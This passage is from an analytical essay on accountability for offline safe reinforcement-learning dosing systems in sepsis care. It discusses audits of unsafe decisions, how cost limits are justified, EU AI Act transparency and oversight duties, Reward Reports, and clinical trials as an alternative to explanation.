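Defenders of explanations can accept most of this and still argue that explanations should be for developers and auditors, not doctors at the bedside. Developers and auditors have more time, can compare many decisions, and can test what an explanation suggests before any patient is at risk. Sivaraman and colleagues found that each clinician they observed tended to trust the system equally for all kinds of patients. They similarly suggest that developers work with experts to check the system's recommendations for particular kinds of patients, and show doctors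 only the recommendations that pass.

There is some evidence that explanations can reveal faults. The agent in Anderson and colleagues' war game predicted large penalties for harming its allies, even when it was attacking enemies and would never choose to harm an ally. During training it had sometimes attacked allies at random, and its predictions still reflected those attacks. Eight participants noticed this, all of whom had seen the reward bars. They were only about one in eight of the people shown the bars, but none had any training in AI, and a developer would probably do better. Shefin and colleagues' graphs also helped people choose the safer of two agents, a task closer to an auditor's than to a doctor's.

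The Ms. Pacman results are less encouraging. Three of the four explanations did little to help participants identify an agent's goal, which is a typical debugging task. But the participants were members of the public who answered 16 questions in about 14 minutes. None of the studies described here tested whether professional developers or auditors find more faults in an offline safe policy when they have explanations.

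*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) shows what an audit of the AI Clinician might involve. The study used expert opinion and earlier research to define four unsafe decisions, then counted how often doctors had made them.

| Unsafe decision | Recorded situations where it was possible | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no treatment for very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
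| Highest vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid for a patient with very low blood pressure who probably lacks fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Highest fluid dose for a patient who probably has too much fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

They then retrained the system offline with a fixed penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, rather than a limit on unsafe decisions. Doctors had made unsafe decisions at 21,489 of the 984,269 recorded points, or 2.2%. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, or 1.9%. The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90, partly because the new score includes the penalties. A value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived, so neither estimate is a good guide to real outcomes.

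The audit needed only a list of dangerous decisions and a count, not an explanation of the policy, but an explanation did help to test the list. Festor and colleagues used Shapley values to find out which kinds of patients had received the unsafe decisions from their doctors. Doctors who left very low blood pressure untreated had mostly done so in patients who were less ill in other ways, which suggests that some had made a reasonable choice to wait. If so, the penalty may teach the system to treat patients unnecessarily, and the retrained policy did recommend low doses of vasopressor more often.

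The retrained system would still make 94% as many unsafe decisions as the original. One likely reason is that it gives everyone in a group the same dose, even if only some of them have low blood pressure. A shield could block all of these decisions, because each rule depends only on the dose and a few recorded measurements. But it would also block decisions to wait when the doctors were right to do so.

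## What accountability requires beyond an explanation

Suppose a hospital uses an offline safe policy to recommend vasopressor doses for 1,000 sepsis patients a year. Vasopressors can disturb heart rhythm, so the designers assigned a cost of 1 to each patient who suffers a serious disturbance and limited the average cost per patient to 0.02. In the first year, the policy's doses harm 20 patients, the most the limit allows. One of them is Maria, whose heart never fully recovers.

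Suppose also that investigators have a perfect account of the network, so they can trace Maria's dose from her blood pressure through every critic's prediction and know which past patients influenced it. They still can't tell why the designers counted heart rhythm but not the loss of fingers, which vasopressors can also cause by cutting off blood supply. Nor can they tell who settled on 0.02, who chose records from a hospital with younger patients, or who approved the system for Maria's ward.

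Habli and colleagues give two conditions for moral accountability, control and understanding, and in Maria's case these are split between different people. The designers controlled the cost and the limit but never saw her, and the doctor who did see her had no say in either. Sun and colleagues' Accountable Offline Controller, which counts a decision as accountable if recorded cases support it, would leave the same questions open.

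### Justifying the limit

Maria's injury doesn't show that the system malfunctioned, because the limit allowed for it. Someone therefore has to defend the figure of 0.02.

The obvious comparison is with doctors working alone. The policy harmed 20 of the 1,000 patients. If the doctors would have harmed 30, it prevented ten injuries, but if they would have harmed ten, it caused ten more while staying within its limit. Even a policy that lowers the average risk can raise it for some patients. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 have kidney disease and all 20 injured patients are among them. Their risk under the policy is 20%, but with the doctors alone it might have been 3%, the same as everyone else's.

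The limit also puts a price on injuries. If training finds the best policy under a limit κ, then in the usual case

$$\frac{dV^*(\kappa)}{d\kappa}=\lambda^*$$

where V* is the highest reward that any policy can achieve within the limit, and λ* is the final Lagrange multiplier. In words: the multiplier is the extra reward available from loosening the limit slightly. With the AI Clinician's reward of ±100, one more survivor is worth 200 points. If λ* is 50, one more injury would buy 50 points, so about four more injuries would save one more life. By keeping the limit at 0.02, the hospital turns down that trade. This may be right if the injuries are permanent, and is much harder to defend if they pass within a day.

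Developers could easily log the multiplier, and it would give a hospital committee something concrete to debate. It can't settle the matter, though, because it depends on the critics' predictions, which may be wrong. A stricter limit also isn't always safer, as with the policy that gave almost no vasopressor.

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) argue that for many systems, choosing what to optimize amounts to a political decision, partly because it creates risks for various groups. If so, engineers shouldn't make that decision alone, and Maria's family can reasonably ask who took part in it.

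### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. It divides those duties between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it (here, the hospital). A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product under the Act's Annex I or a safety component of one, or because Annex III lists its use, such as credit scoring.

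A dosing system sold as a medical device would probably fall under Annex I. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a regulated product counts as high-risk only if it needs a third-party assessment. EU rules on medical devices generally require one for software that guides treatment.

Three articles in the Commission's current text of the Act matter most for Maria's case:

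- *Article 13* requires enough transparency for the hospital to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, foreseeable risks, oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs. The instructions have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".
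- *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it.
- *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken".

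Maria would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86, because it covers only the uses listed in Annex III and dosing doesn't seem to be one of them. The closest is emergency triage, which is quite different from dosing. The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include software that sets the order in which an emergency department sees patients, provided that it makes no clinical assessment.

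Maria might have a right to an explanation under data protection law. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because data protection law already contains an equivalent right. But that right concerns automated decisions, and the hospital could reply that a doctor chose Maria's dose.

Even where Article 86 applies, people disagree about what a sufficient explanation is. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. This is close to Lipton's demand for falsifiable claims. A list of the five variables that most affected Maria's dose would hardly meet that standard, because it wouldn't show her what would count as a mistake.

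Most of these duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. It did not postpone Article 86, but the right in that article probably has little effect until December 2027, because it relies on the classification of Annex III systems, which starts to apply then.

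The amended Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly. If the provider starts selling Maria's system before August 2028 and doesn't significantly change its design, Articles 13 and 14 might never apply to it. Even so, systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. The Commission may limit some duties for products such as medical devices where existing law protects people at least as well.

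Providers also lack detailed standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. It is therefore still unclear how much transparency Article 13 will require of a neural network in practice.

An explanation of Maria's dose could meet only a few of these duties:

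| Duty | Could an explanation of one decision meet it? | What else the duty needs |
|---|---|---|
| Let the hospital interpret the output (Article 13) | Partly, if it is faithful | Instructions on what the output means and when to distrust it |
| State expected accuracy and foreseeable risks (Article 13) | No | Test results and their uncertainty |
| Let staff notice abnormal behaviour (Article 14) | Partly | Logs of many decisions, and someone who monitors them |
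| Let staff override or stop the system (Article 14) | No | A working control, and enough time and authority to use it |
| Give the main elements of a decision (Article 86) | Yes, if a patient can understand it | A record of the patient's data at the time |
| Describe the system's role in a decision (Article 86) | No | A record of what the doctor saw and then did |

Formally meeting the duties in Article 14 doesn't guarantee effective oversight, since doctors in a simulation let some unsafe recommendations through even though the errors were extreme.

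American law gives readable systems an advantage. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A small decision tree might meet that condition, while a network that outputs only a dose almost certainly wouldn't. Software that fails the condition is still allowed, but it generally falls under the Food and Drug Administration's rules for devices.

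In 2024, the agency and its Canadian and British counterparts issued transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. The principles are recommendations, and they define transparency as clear communication of a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. Like Article 13, they cover much more than explanations of individual outputs, and they allow for the possibility that no such explanation exists.

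### Keeping a record of the choices

Gilbert and colleagues designed Reward Reports to record the human choices behind a system that learns from feedback. A report has six sections:

1. *System details*: who runs the system, and since when.
2. *Optimization intent*: what the system should achieve, which measures its reward includes, and which ones people monitor separately.
3. *Institutional interface*: whom the system affects, whether it explains its decisions, and how people can contest them.
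4. *Implementation*: how the designers built the reward and combined its terms, where the data came from, and what they discarded.
5. *Evaluation*: how they tested the system, how far the results apply to real use, and which safety standards it must meet.
6. *System maintenance*: when to revisit the report, which events should trigger an early review, and what has changed so far.

The last section is the main difference from earlier formats such as model cards, which describe a model at one point in time. For Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the questions included which outputs would make the designers take it offline and who could veto its public use.

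An offline policy's documentation needs updating even though the policy doesn't learn while in use. If doctors follow the policy, the hospital's new records will contain the doses it recommended, and retraining on those records would treat them as doctors' independent choices. If the policy rarely recommended a high dose, the new records would also contain less evidence about high doses, leaving the next version with even less basis for recommending one. The hospital would use the document's maintenance section to record how many of the new doses came from the system's advice.

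Gilbert and colleagues didn't write their format for offline safe learning. For a system like Maria's, the record would need at least these entries:

| Entry | What it should contain | What it would tell Maria's investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Hospitals, dates, excluded patients, and who chose them | Whether the system learned from patients like her |
| Definition of cost | The harms counted, the harms left out, and the reasons | Why heart rhythm counted and fingers didn't |
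| Cost limit | The number, who approved it, the doctors' own rate of harm, and the expected harm in each group of patients | Who accepted 20 injuries, and on what grounds |
| Poorly covered states | Where few patients had received the recommended dose, and what the system does there | Whether her dose was mostly a guess |
| Evaluation | The method, its assumptions, the effective sample size and the range of estimates | What the hospital knew when it approved the system |
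| Approval and changes | Who approved each version, and what changed | Who could have stopped it |

Most of this fits under Gilbert and colleagues' questions; the cost limit, for example, belongs with the safety standards. Poorly covered states should have their own entry, because a general answer about sampling bias could easily leave out that only two patients had ever received a particular dose.

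Investigators would also need a log of the decision, containing the patient's data as the system received them, the version of the policy, the recommendation and the doctor's response. If the policy samples its candidate doses at random, as FOCAL does, the log must also include the random draw. Otherwise nobody could reproduce the recommendation, even with access to the network.

The 2022 policy paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* proposes making such reports part of certification and predicts that they will be useful in disputes over liability. If the designers had written down how they expected the system to behave, a court could compare that with what happened to Maria. This could also discourage honesty, since a developer who records a weakness creates evidence against itself. A regulator could counter this by treating an unrecorded weakness as worse than a recorded one. Gilbert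 and colleagues include example reports, among them one on a game-playing system and one on traffic control. These show that people can fill in the format, but they don't show that it makes anyone more accountable.

### Can strong testing replace an explanation?

Medicine often relies on treatments that have been tested but not fully explained. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials show that it works, although nobody fully understands how. Defenders of opaque policies can argue that a hospital should judge a dosing system by its test results too. Patients care more about surviving than about whether anyone can follow the calculation, and a policy can be dangerous even if the explanation of it is accurate.

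Some tests don't need patients. Developers can count a policy's unsafe decisions in recorded situations, as Festor and colleagues did in their audit. If the policy is a table, like the AI Clinician's, they can check every row.

Finding out whether patients do better under the policy is much harder. Estimates from old records often depend on a few patients, so strong evidence requires a trial. The hospital could first run the policy without showing doctors its recommendations, to catch obviously bad doses, and then randomly assign patients to treatment with or without the policy's advice.

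A trial can measure common harms fairly well. If none of n patients suffers a certain harm, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. That limit is about 2% for 150 patients and 0.1% for 3,000.

The same arithmetic shows that testing is weak for rare decisions. Suppose the policy gives an unusual dose to one patient in 500. In a trial with 3,000 patients in the group that follows its advice, about six would receive that dose. If none of the six was harmed, the true risk could still be as high as 39%. If the researchers could read the policy, they would at least see that it gives the unusual dose and to which patients, and they could study those patients separately. SYMPOL's tree was useful in this way because readers could see that it never mentioned the goal.

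A policy can also change more easily than a drug. Each retraining produces a new network, to which the earlier trial may not apply. Hospitals may also use an unchanged network on kinds of patients that the trial didn't include. Defenders of testing can sensibly reply that hospitals should monitor results continuously and repeat the trial after major changes. But monitoring detects a fault only after it has harmed some patients, and repeated trials are expensive.

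The case for testing is therefore strongest when harms are frequent, outcomes appear quickly and the policy stays the same. A good trial could then justify using an opaque policy even if nobody could explain its doses. Maria would still need a log and an explanation of her own dose to find out whether the system had misread her chart, and the trial couldn't justify the limit of 0.02. For doses too rare to test, a simpler option is for the system to make no recommendation and leave the decision to the doctor.
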